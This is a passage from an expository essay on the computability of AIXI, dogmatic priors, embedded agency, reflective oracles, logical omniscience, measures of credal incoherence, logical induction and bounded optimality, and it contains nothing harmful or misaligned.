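Leike and Hutter use the same construction to show that no program computes AIXI's actions. Suppose one did. Then some computable environment would run this program, give no reward while the agent acts as the program does, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first departure. AIXI would learn that following the program brings no reward, and its expected reward from doing so would fall towards zero. But AIXI gave this environment some positive weight at the start, so its expected reward from departing is always at least that weight. AIXI would therefore eventually depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions. This holds for every choice of universal machine.

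### What "approximating AIXI" can mean

Computability theorists call a quantity limit-computable if a program can produce a series of estimates that settles on the right value, even if nothing signals when it has settled. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable, because a second program can run it, output "no" at first, and change the output to "yes" if it stops. Leike and Hutter argue that a standard for a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because ordinary computers cannot approach anything harder. Otherwise, they write, the standard would be "useless to guide practical research".

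AIXI as Hutter originally defined it does not pass this test, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value. Either is then optimal, but a tie-breaking rule has to establish that there is a tie, and estimates of two equal values can keep switching order forever. Second, some environment programs eventually stop producing output, and Hutter's definition for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that never end. An agent that follows this definition would reject a reward of 1 in an environment that then ends and take a reward of 0.01 in one that continues but gives no further reward.

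Leike and Hutter therefore change the definition so that every reward counts when it arrives. They also accept an agent whose expected reward is always within some small amount ε of the best possible. With both changes, the agent is limit-computable.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition, unlimited future | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |
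| AIXI, original definition, finite lifetime | not computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI, revised definition, unlimited future | not computable | limit-computable |
| Agent that knows the probabilities of its computable environment | limit-computable | computable |

For the original definition with an unlimited future, Leike and Hutter prove the results only for certain universal machines. They leave open whether an exactly optimal AIXI is limit-computable under the revised definition. An agent that already knows the probabilities of its environment is computable to within ε, even with an unlimited future. Learning from all possible programs is therefore a deeper obstacle than planning ahead, which takes a lot of computation but which a computer could in principle do.

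Limit-computability does not provide a usable rate of convergence. If a program could work out in advance how long the estimates need to come within a given distance of the right answer, one could run them for that long and stop, and the answer would be computable. Leike and Hutter construct universal machines for which any agent within one ninth of AIXI's best value would have to solve the halting problem, which is to decide which programs stop. For these machines, no computable function of the situation gives a sufficient computing time. Solomonoff's predictions also lack a computable rate of convergence on any universal machine, because such a rate would make the predictor computable, and it would then fail on Putnam's sequence.

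The limit of 100 errors in the earlier example is consistent with this because it concerns the number of observations, not computing time. The ideal predictor converges quickly on the truth as data arrive. Programs approach that predictor as they are given more computing time, but nobody can say in general how fast. Computable predictors can meet weaker standards than Solomonoff's, as logical inductors do for mathematical statements.

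In another sense, computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) fix a universal machine and score each agent by a weighted average, over all environments, of its expected reward from the start. A computable agent can come within any distance of AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first k actions in a table, for large enough k, and doing anything afterwards. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, a table for the first 459 steps brings the agent within 0.01. With only two possible percepts at each step, this table has about 10¹³⁸ entries, and there is no general method for filling it in. The agent is also close to optimal only when judged from the start, whereas the stricter standard in *On the Computability of AIXI* requires it to be within ε of optimal after every history.

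Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, where t limits the computing time for each decision and l limits program length. Its candidates are programs that output an action and an estimate of the reward they expect from then on. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the candidates proven never to overestimate their own value, as measured by AIXI's mixture. For each decision, it runs each remaining program for at most t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a bad program could be selected every time by outputting the maximum reward as its estimate.

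AIXItl considers only programs within the limits t and l that have a short enough proof that they never overestimate their own value. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any of these programs, measured by the values they can justify. His result does not show how close AIXItl comes to AIXI. AIXItl also excludes a program that acts very well if the proof about its estimates is too long. The time for one decision can reach about t × 2^l. If l is 400 bits, enough for a 50-byte program, 2^l already exceeds Lloyd's figure of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole universe.

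Researchers who build working systems simplify the problem instead. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with models that predict from a limited stretch of recent history, and replaced full planning with random sampling of possible futures. Their agent learned simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. More computing time brings such an agent closer to the best plan for its smaller set of models, but not closer to AIXI if no model in the set describes the environment.

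### Many AIXIs

Everything so far assumed a fixed universal machine. For Solomonoff's predictor, a poor choice of machine adds only a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that a poor choice can make AIXI lose almost all the reward it could have earned.

In a third environment, H, lever 1 pays 0.5 as before, but after the first pull of lever 2 neither lever ever pays again. If the universal machine happens to give H a short program, the weights could be 0.9 for H, 0.08 for B and 0.02 for A. With m pulls left, trying lever 2 is then worth 0.06m − 0.04 and staying with lever 1 is worth 0.5m, so the agent never tries lever 2, however long its future. It also never corrects its prior, because lever 1 pays 0.5 in all three environments. If A is the true environment, the agent forever gets half of what it could have had.

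Leike and Hutter call a prior of this kind dogmatic and prove that one exists for every computable policy π (a rule that picks an action after any history). They define an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then mix this environment with the usual mixture in the proportion 1 to ε. For ε = 0.01, AIXI starts out giving the new environment a probability of about 99%, and following π produces no evidence against it. The expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π as long as it expects a value greater than ε from doing so.

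An AIXI can therefore do worse than random guessing. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, and π is a rule that gets a third of the bits right. An AIXI with the matching prior also gets a third right, while random guessing gets half. For any universal machine, there is another whose AIXI gets almost the lowest possible score, as measured by the first machine. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some machine. Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent has this property when all computable environments are allowed, because for each agent there are environments where it gets high reward and the others get low reward.

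A series of programs with growing computing time therefore approaches a particular AIXI only after someone has chosen the machine, and different choices can lead to agents that behave in opposite ways. Requiring short translators between a machine and some standard one would not rule out unnatural machines such as the dogmatic one if π is simple. By Leike and Hutter's count, the translator that runs the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to contain π, but a simple π keeps it short. The test also needs a standard machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate one another, but his method gave no answer.

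The damage is limited to certain settings. If AIXI looks only one step ahead, it predicts sequences well whichever machine is used, because a threat about the distant future cannot influence it. Bayesian agents also overcome a bad prior in a well-studied class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look further and further ahead. AIXI gets stuck when exploring might do irreversible harm.

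One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit-computable agent based on it. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee also measures the shortfall only against the best value still possible in the agent's current situation. An agent can therefore satisfy it by entering a trap where its actions no longer matter, and people would hardly consider that agent better than a cautious one.

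### An agent outside its own world

AIXI chooses actions as if from outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI considers no hypothesis in which something can overwrite its policy, whereas a real machine consists of parts that the world can damage or alter.

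*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, centres on this contrast. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. It has no fixed boundary that actions and observations cross, and it can inspect and change itself. They argue that models like AIXI leave out the problems that real agents have to solve, and that more computing power would not correct this omission.

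AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below. Its own actions are harder to compute, so a world that contains another AIXI is not among its hypotheses. The guarantees about AIXI's predictions assume that the true environment is among them, so they do not cover such a world. Bounded agents have a similar problem. A predictor that runs each of many hypotheses for a million steps needs far more than a million steps itself, so it cannot predict an exact copy of itself by running the copy.

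The most direct repair is to let AIXI treat its own actions as part of the data. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which does this by applying Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history of actions and observations. They test it on perhaps the simplest environment, in which the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule, although ordinary AIXI's predictor learns it. The actions in these sequences follow no computable pattern, which disturbs the weights the predictor gives to hypotheses. A standard adjustment that makes the predictor's probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for every deterministic environment, but its effect on random ones is unknown. Wyeth and Hutter picked the actions adversarially, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

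### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a more thorough repair, reflective oracles. An oracle in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a given machine, which may itself query the oracle, will output 1 with probability greater than p. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

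This last rule defeats Putnam's construction. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle gives consistent answers about all such machines at once.

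AIXI's hypotheses can then include every environment that a machine with this oracle can generate. AIXI with the oracle is such a machine, so its hypotheses now include worlds that contain another AIXI. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in 2016 to address the grain of truth problem from game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game come to play close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability to what the others will actually do. Priors that meet this condition are hard to find. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain why in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), using an example with two players. If player 1's best strategy is missing from player 2's hypotheses, adding it changes player 2's beliefs and may change player 2's best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from player 1's hypotheses,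 and adding it may change player 1's best strategy again, and so on. A solution needs a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend and correct the 2016 result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They say the earlier paper dealt with games whose rules the players do not know, and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the set. Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game come to play close to a Nash equilibrium. If they do not know the rules, the result holds for players who use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to their current credences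 and act for a while as if it were true.

All these strategies are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an advantage over ordinary AIXI, because a program can output an estimate at any time, and its estimates converge to the reflective version. However, limit-computability does not provide a rate of convergence. All the players must also consult the same oracle. Bounded agents that each estimate the oracle's answers may stop at different estimates, and the convergence theorems do not cover that case. Wyeth and Hutter also note that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve itself. Self-improvement matters to a real agent partly because its computing power is limited.

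Meulemans and colleagues go further and remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour, so the agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Instead of a reflective oracle, the agents use a predictor called a Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists.

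These agents behave differently from AIXI even with unlimited computing power. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its action as an input from outside defects, because defecting earns it more points whatever the other does. An agent that predicts itself and its copy together takes its own choice as evidence about the copy's. It expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Even if the copies are imperfect, cooperating has the higher expected value with these payoffs if the probability that their choices match is above 5/7 whether the agent cooperates or defects.

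Meulemans and colleagues argue that this reasoning follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. A program for a universe with two similar agents can describe the agent once and use the description twice, so it is shorter than a program for two unrelated agents. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment. A causal decision theorist can accept that the behaviour is evidence and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. The dispute over Newcomb's problem therefore also arises for uncomputable agents, and a series of bounded agents could approach either ideal, depending on how its designers treat the agent's own actions.

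Meulemans and colleagues suggest their agents as a model for current AI systems built on networks that predict both actions and observations. The agents resemble these systems in form, but the paper's convergence theorems require the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, which nobody has shown for any trained network.

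## Whether beliefs can be nearly coherent

No real agent can implement AIXI, because it considers every program. But even an ideal Bayesian with a handful of hypotheses has to be logically omniscient, which people and computers are not. Some philosophers have argued that no agent can notice the easy consequences of its beliefs and miss only the hard ones, so people and computers can't come close to the ideal in that way. Others measure how far an agent's credences are from coherence and argue that closer is better.

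### An agent that never misses an easy step

Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, call a consequence trivial if the agent can reach it with at most n applications of basic inference rules. One such rule lets her infer q from p and "if p then q". Suppose that n is at least 1 and that she believes every trivial consequence of her beliefs. If she believes the premises of a 1,000-line proof, she also believes the first line, which follows from them in one step. Each later line follows in one step from things she already believes, so she believes every line down to the last. The same reasoning applies to a proof of any length, so she believes everything that can be proved from her beliefs.

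Anyone who is not logically omniscient misses something easy. If someone accepts the premises of a proof but not its conclusion, there is a first line she does not accept, and it follows in one step from lines she does accept. Mark Jago calls this an epistemic oversight. He finds these oversights bizarre but accepts that they must exist, and he suggests that it is never a definite fact that an agent has a particular one. Bjerring and Skipper agree that oversights exist but reject this attempt to make them harmless.

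Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, reaches a similar result for a standard way of modelling knowledge. In this approach, a world is a complete description of how things might be, and an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world she has not ruled out. If all the worlds are consistent, every logical truth is true in all of them, so the agent knows every logical truth. To model a less than ideal agent, we have to add impossible worlds. But if we add all of them, including worlds where it both rains and does not rain, the agent may fail to draw any conclusion. We want to add only worlds whose contradictions take some work to find.

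Bjerring proves that if every world settles every sentence, there are no inconsistent worlds whose contradictions all take many steps to derive. Suppose p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" are true at a world and r is false. Deriving a contradiction from these sentences alone takes two steps, but the world must also settle q. If q is true, then q and "if q then r" contradict the falsity of r in one step. If q is false, then p and "if p then q" contradict the falsity of q in one step. The same argument applies to longer chains, because somewhere in the chain a true sentence must come just before a false one.

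The proof for all worlds uses the same idea. If every "not" sentence and every "if" sentence in a complete world agrees with its parts, the world is an ordinary assignment of truth values and is consistent. An inconsistent world must therefore contain a sentence that disagrees with its parts, and an agent can expose the disagreement in one step. Bjerring proves this for propositional logic, the logic of words such as "not", "and" and "if", and expects something similar for stronger logics.

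The result does not apply to worlds that leave some sentences open. If the world in the example leaves q open, it contains no one-step contradiction. Bjerring thinks such partial worlds are the most promising way to avoid the result, but we need some rule about how much a world may leave open. A world that leaves open even whether "p or not p" is true is not a serious possibility for a competent reasoner.

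### Counting the steps

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is to treat logical competence as an ability. A competent agent who is asked whether q is true can reason her way to q and say yes, although she did not believe q before the question. If she can reach p in one step of reasoning and "if p then q" in two, she can reach q in four, because combining them takes one more. This blocks the closure argument because every new line of a proof uses up steps, so an agent limited to five steps cannot finish a proof that needs 1,000.

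We can arrange agents in a series by n, the number of inference steps they can take. At n = 0 the agent infers nothing. As n grows, each consequence eventually becomes derivable and remains so, and the limit agent can derive them all. But every agent in the series misses infinitely many consequences, just as each computable predictor in the series built to answer Putnam failed on infinitely many sequences.

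The limit also depends on the agent's rules. Bjerring and Skipper mention an agent whose only rule is to infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". From those two premises it can infer only "not p", however many steps it is allowed, so more time still leaves it far from omniscient.

Counting steps also understates the work of reasoning. In the model, an agent can come to believe q if some chain of n steps leads to it, but she has to find that chain. If she has ten possible moves at each step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible chains. An agent who has not found the proof may also have good reason to think the theorem is probably true, which a model that represents only belief cannot capture.

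### Measuring distance from coherence

Credences can represent partial confidence, and they can be incoherent to different degrees. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that agents can be more or less rational. Her other main claim, according to Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled*, is that thinkers who cannot be ideally rational should try to approximate the ideal.

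Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. The probability axioms require these credences to add up to 1. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if A is false. She spends $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing.

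We can also score her credences for accuracy. One common penalty is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false).

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sure betting loss | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
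| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The agent who moves from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.55) halves her sure loss and becomes slightly more accurate whether or not A is true. She improves on both counts again if she moves on to (0.5, 0.5).

The gain in accuracy follows from geometry. If we plot each pair of credences as a point, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the truth is at one end of that line. The squared error is the squared distance to the truth. The closest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The segment between these two points is perpendicular to the line, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end is 0.02 plus 0.50, the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that end. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces the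 squared error by exactly 0.02, whichever end is the truth.

Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved a general version of this. They measure an agent's incoherence by the distance from her credences to the closest coherent ones, using any of a large family of distances that correspond to reasonable accuracy scores. If she moves straight towards those closest credences, every part of the move makes her less incoherent and more accurate, whatever the truth is. In 2018 they showed that an agent can reduce her guaranteed betting loss at the same time.

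The guarantee covers only this route. An agent who moves from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.6) becomes fully coherent, but if A is true, her squared error rises from 0.52 to 0.72. Moving to (0.7, 0.4) makes her less incoherent but much less accurate if A is false. One could still say that (0.7, 0.4) is better in one respect, because an agent with those credences passes up a sure gain in accuracy of only 0.005 instead of 0.02. But that judgment relies on a further principle about how to compare imperfect agents, which De Bona and Staffel's theorem does not establish.

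An agent's sure betting loss is also a poor guide to how well she will bet in general. An agent with credences of 0.99 in A and 0.01 in not-A is coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. But she will pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so she will lose her 99 cents if A is false. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that the size of an agent's sure loss is a poor measure of how well her credences guide her actions, and that accuracy scores of the kind used here are a better one.

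David Thorstad raises a more practical worry in *Accuracy and Coherence*, an article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. He argues that, beyond a certain point, agents often become more accurate in ways that make them less coherent. Suppose A is true, and an agent judges A by one good method and not-A by another. She ends up with credences of 0.9 and 0.3, which are as incoherent as 0.6 and 0.6, but her squared error is only 0.10. If she had used a single weaker method that gave 0.6 and 0.4, her credences would be coherent but her error would be 0.32. Staffel can reply that the agent should use both good methods and then correct her credences to 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers her error to 0.08. This correction is easy for two sentences, but for thousands of logically related sentences it may take more effort than it is worth.

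The agent may not even be able to tell which way to move her credence. Jackson points out that most people would give an unproven mathematical theorem a credence of 0.5. Moving towards the closest coherent credence is certain to make her more accurate, but that credence is 1 if the sentence really is a theorem and 0 if its negation is. She cannot use De Bona and Staffel's guarantee until she knows which, and once she knows, she can adopt the correct credence without it.

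Learning is another difficulty, because Bayes' rule assumes that the agent starts out coherent. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 that A and E are both true but only 0.2 in E. If she then learns E, the rule gives her a credence of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, in A, which is impossible. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) extends one of the main betting arguments for Bayes' rule to incoherent agents and derives a property that a plan for updating should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

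### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Economists know a related problem as the theory of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They showed that when one condition for the best outcome cannot hold, meeting the other conditions is not generally best. Suppose a monopolist pollutes a river and nobody can make it pay for the damage. Breaking up the monopoly would bring the market closer to the economists' ideal in one respect, but it would also increase production and pollution, so people might be worse off.

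Credences can behave in the same way. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in A, and so 0.4 in not-A. A bounded agent has the right credence in A but also has 0.6 in not-A, which she cannot change. She could still become coherent by lowering her credence in A to 0.4. But given the probability that the evidence supports, this would raise her expected squared error from 0.52 to 0.56, so she does better to stay incoherent. The ideal agent's expected squared error is 0.48. The bounded agent cannot take De Bona and Staffel's safe route because it requires changing both credences.

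Coherence and respect for evidence are different norms, and an agent who cannot fully satisfy both may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Staffel devotes a chapter of *Unsettled Thoughts* to ideals that consist of several norms.

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo applied the theory of the second best to belief in 2019. He distinguishes norms of perfection, which say what perfect agents do, from norms of compensation, which tell imperfect agents how to make up for their faults. A perfect reasoner has no reason to check her proofs, for instance, but a fallible one often should. A fallible reasoner who imitated the perfect one by never checking would be more like her in this respect but would make more mistakes.

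### A market that becomes coherent

An agent with a credence of 0.5 in an unproven theorem needs some way to improve that credence before she has the proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, an algorithm that improves such credences and makes them coherent in the limit.

The algorithm works like a stock market for mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the algorithm sets prices for claims, which are its credences, and a separate process proves more theorems. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the day's prices. Their running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, and the amounts they trade must vary smoothly with the prices.

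On any day, the theorems proved so far leave open many possibilities about which claims are true. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these possibilities, it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor is an algorithm that no such trader exploits.

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the traders, restrict each so that it cannot lose more than a fixed budget, and combine them into one big trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the big trader's trades would gain at most $1/2ⁿ whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades vary continuously with the prices. The big trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. If any individual trader could gain without limit, the big trader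 would too, because the others can lose only a limited amount. So no individual trader can gain without limit.

If A and not-A are both priced at 0.6, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will have to pay out exactly $1. A trader that sells both whenever the prices add up to more than 1.10 makes at least 10 cents each time. (To keep its trades smooth, it can start selling small amounts at 1.05 and sell more as the sum rises.) If the sum went above 1.10 on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would have no limit. Since no trader exploits the market, this can happen on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any other gap, and for sums below 1 if the trader buys instead of selling, so the sum approaches 1, as coherence requires.

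Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the price of each claim converges to a limit and that the limits form a coherent probability distribution, in which every theorem has probability 1. This limit agent is logically omniscient. No program can compute it, but it is limit-computable in Leike and Hutter's sense.

If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1 as n grows, even if proving it would take far longer than n days. If no fast method can find a pattern in a series of remote digits of π, the price of a share in the claim that a given digit in the series is 7 comes close to 10 cents. Savage's bettor could therefore bet on such a digit at reasonable odds without computing it.

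These results concern the long run and don't guarantee that the prices are coherent on any particular day. One could replace the prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in that time. As with Solomonoff's predictor, no program can work out in general how long convergence takes. A program that could do so for every price could also separate the provable claims of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved impossible. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

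Logical induction therefore shows mathematically that a computable series of credences can converge on a coherent, logically omniscient agent. But De Bona and Staffel's measures are more useful for finding out how incoherent a real reasoner is today, or how quickly more computing time would reduce the incoherence.

### Whether coherence is the right standard

Both approaches treat the coherent agent as the standard. The philosopher Jennifer Carr defended such standards in 2022. In her view, ideal epistemologists study what rationality requires when human limits are set aside, and this kind of evaluation is real and useful even if nobody can meet the standard. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, quotes Ralph Wedgwood's version of the idea, in which an angel in the thinker's head knows all her mental states and does every calculation she needs.

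Thorstad replies that our bodies and minds limit what rationality can require of us. Nobody can require a person to lift a five-ton boulder or to carry out reasoning that is beyond her. Even if she could do a long calculation, she may have better uses for the time, just as it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train. Simple rules can also do better than complicated ones when the complicated ones fit accidental patterns in the data.

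Many violations of coherence could then result from reasonable thinking. Suppose the best procedure an agent has the resources to use sometimes produces incoherent credences, such as 0.6 and 0.6. Thorstad leaves open whether those credences are rational because the procedure was, or irrational but avoidable only by wasting effort. He also allows that ideal and bounded rationality might be two compatible kinds of evaluation, though he is inclined to think that there is only one kind and that it takes our limits into account.

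Carr's main objection to bounded standards is that they must excuse some limitations and not others. Limited memory and processing speed make the standards less demanding, while wishful thinking and overrating one's own driving do not. She finds no principled line between the two groups and writes that "whatever sharp line nonideal epistemologists draw, it could have been drawn elsewhere."

Thorstad proposes to draw the line with a distinction from cognitive science. An agent's cognitive architecture is the set of features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. A person's working memory capacity is part of her architecture, but the contents of her memory are not. If she forgets her partner's birthday, her limited memory does not automatically excuse her. An unreliable way of reasoning is not architecture either, because the same mind could have reasoned differently. Thorstad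 admits that the line is not perfectly sharp, but he compares it to the line between culpable and innocent ignorance, which philosophers use without agreeing exactly where it lies.

Carr also argues that bounded standards are partly conventional. She targets Sinan Dogramaci's theory, in which people use praise and criticism to get everyone to form beliefs by the same rules, so that they can rely on what others tell them. Many sets of rules might do this equally well, so a society's choice among them would be arbitrary. Thorstad accepts this about Dogramaci's theory but denies that it applies to bounded rationality in general. A theorist could instead require agents to be as accurate as their architecture allows, which does not depend on any convention.

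His proposal answers Carr's objection fairly well for a single agent at a single time. It is less helpful for comparing agents in a series, because the architecture changes from one to the next. An agent with twice as much memory as another has to meet a higher standard, so both could be fully rational even though one is far more accurate. Carr's ideal is the same for both, so it can be used to rank them. Asking whether agents approach an ideal as they improve therefore requires a fixed standard like Carr's, though it need not prescribe what each agent ought to do.

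### What the ideal leaves open about imperfect minds

We can measure an agent against a fixed standard only if we know its credences and preferences. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that we cannot learn these from the ideal model. A diner might slightly prefer eggplant to Xi'an noodles, then notice that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and choose the Xi'an noodles. Experimenters have often found that people switch like this after seeing an inferior option. The switch seems irrational, because an option she won't choose should not reverse her ranking of the other two.

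Andrew Howes and colleagues explained the switch in 2016 with what Aronowitz calls a structural model, in which the diner has fixed, consistent preferences but only noisy access to them. Seeing that Xi'an noodles clearly beat another dish gives her a hint that she likes them a lot, so she reasonably changes her choice.

Aronowitz contrasts this with a dispositional model, adapted from work by Thomas Icard, that has no hidden ranking. The diner's preferences are just her tendencies to come up with one answer or another. Similarly, balls dropped through the rows of pegs in a Galton board pile up in a bell curve, although the curve is not stored anywhere in the board.

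Aronowitz designs the two models to have the same mathematics and predict the same choices. They differ only in which part of the model counts as the diner's preferences, but that changes the ways in which she is rational.

| | Ideal agent | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a consistent ranking of options | yes | yes | no |
| Chooses as well as possible given the information she has access to | yes | yes | no |
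| Always chooses in line with her preferences | yes | no | yes |

To decide which model is closer to the ideal, we need a way to weigh consistent preferences against choices that reflect them. An ideal agent has both, so the ideal doesn't determine how much each should count. Aronowitz adds that we should not prefer a model just because it portrays people as more rational, since how rational people are is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

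Her explanation is that ideal agents have no inner workings. Decision theorists care about what an ideal agent would choose in each situation, and any mechanism that produced those choices would do. A Dutch book argument, for example, counts against any process that leads an agent to accept the bets. When thinking takes time, one mechanism can be slower than another that produces the same choices, so their inner workings matter.

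Aronowitz says that looking inside the brain would not settle the question either, unless we first had a theory of what makes something in a brain count as a preference. Simplicity helps only in extreme cases. A hidden ranking would be the better explanation if people were almost perfectly consistent, and tendencies would be if they were very erratic, but actual human choices fall somewhere in between.

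The same problem affects measures of incoherence. Suppose a person says yes 60% of the time when we ask her whether A is true, and just as often when we ask whether A is false. She may have coherent credences of 0.5 in each and a habit of saying yes too often. Or her credences may just be her tendencies to say yes, in which case they are both 0.6. By the squared measure, her distance from coherence is zero on the first reading and 0.02 on the second, though her answers are the same on both.

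## The best agent for a given machine

We can ask which program does best on the hardware an agent has, instead of measuring how far the agent is from an ideal. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) uses this question to define bounded optimality.

### Choosing among programs

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent's behaviour by a rule f, which fixes what the agent does at each moment given everything it has observed so far. Doing nothing while it thinks counts as behaviour too. V(f, E) is the expected utility of following the rule across a set of environments E with known probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all rules:

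f_opt = the rule f that maximises V(f, E)

A bounded-optimal agent has the best program l among those that its machine M can run:

l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E)

The second search excludes many rules because no program for M can carry them out in time. An essay on Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is useless if the decision takes more than a few seconds. In tournament chess, a personal computer could run a program that searches every line of play to the end and then makes the best move. But it would lose on time, because the search would take perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too long by Russell and Subramanian's estimate. They call such a program calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started running.

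A bounded-optimal chess program, however, certainly exists. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory holds 2²⁶ bits, so it has 2^(2²⁶) possible programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one program has the highest expected score. The same reasoning applies to the game of naming a number below 1, where an ideal agent has no best option. A machine with limited memory has finitely many programs, so at least one of them outputs the highest number that any of them can.

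Nobody knows which chess program is the best. Bounded optimality ranks programs by how well they perform, even if no one can prove how well that is, whereas AIXItl is restricted to programs with a short enough proof about their own estimates.

### A mail sorter with a deadline

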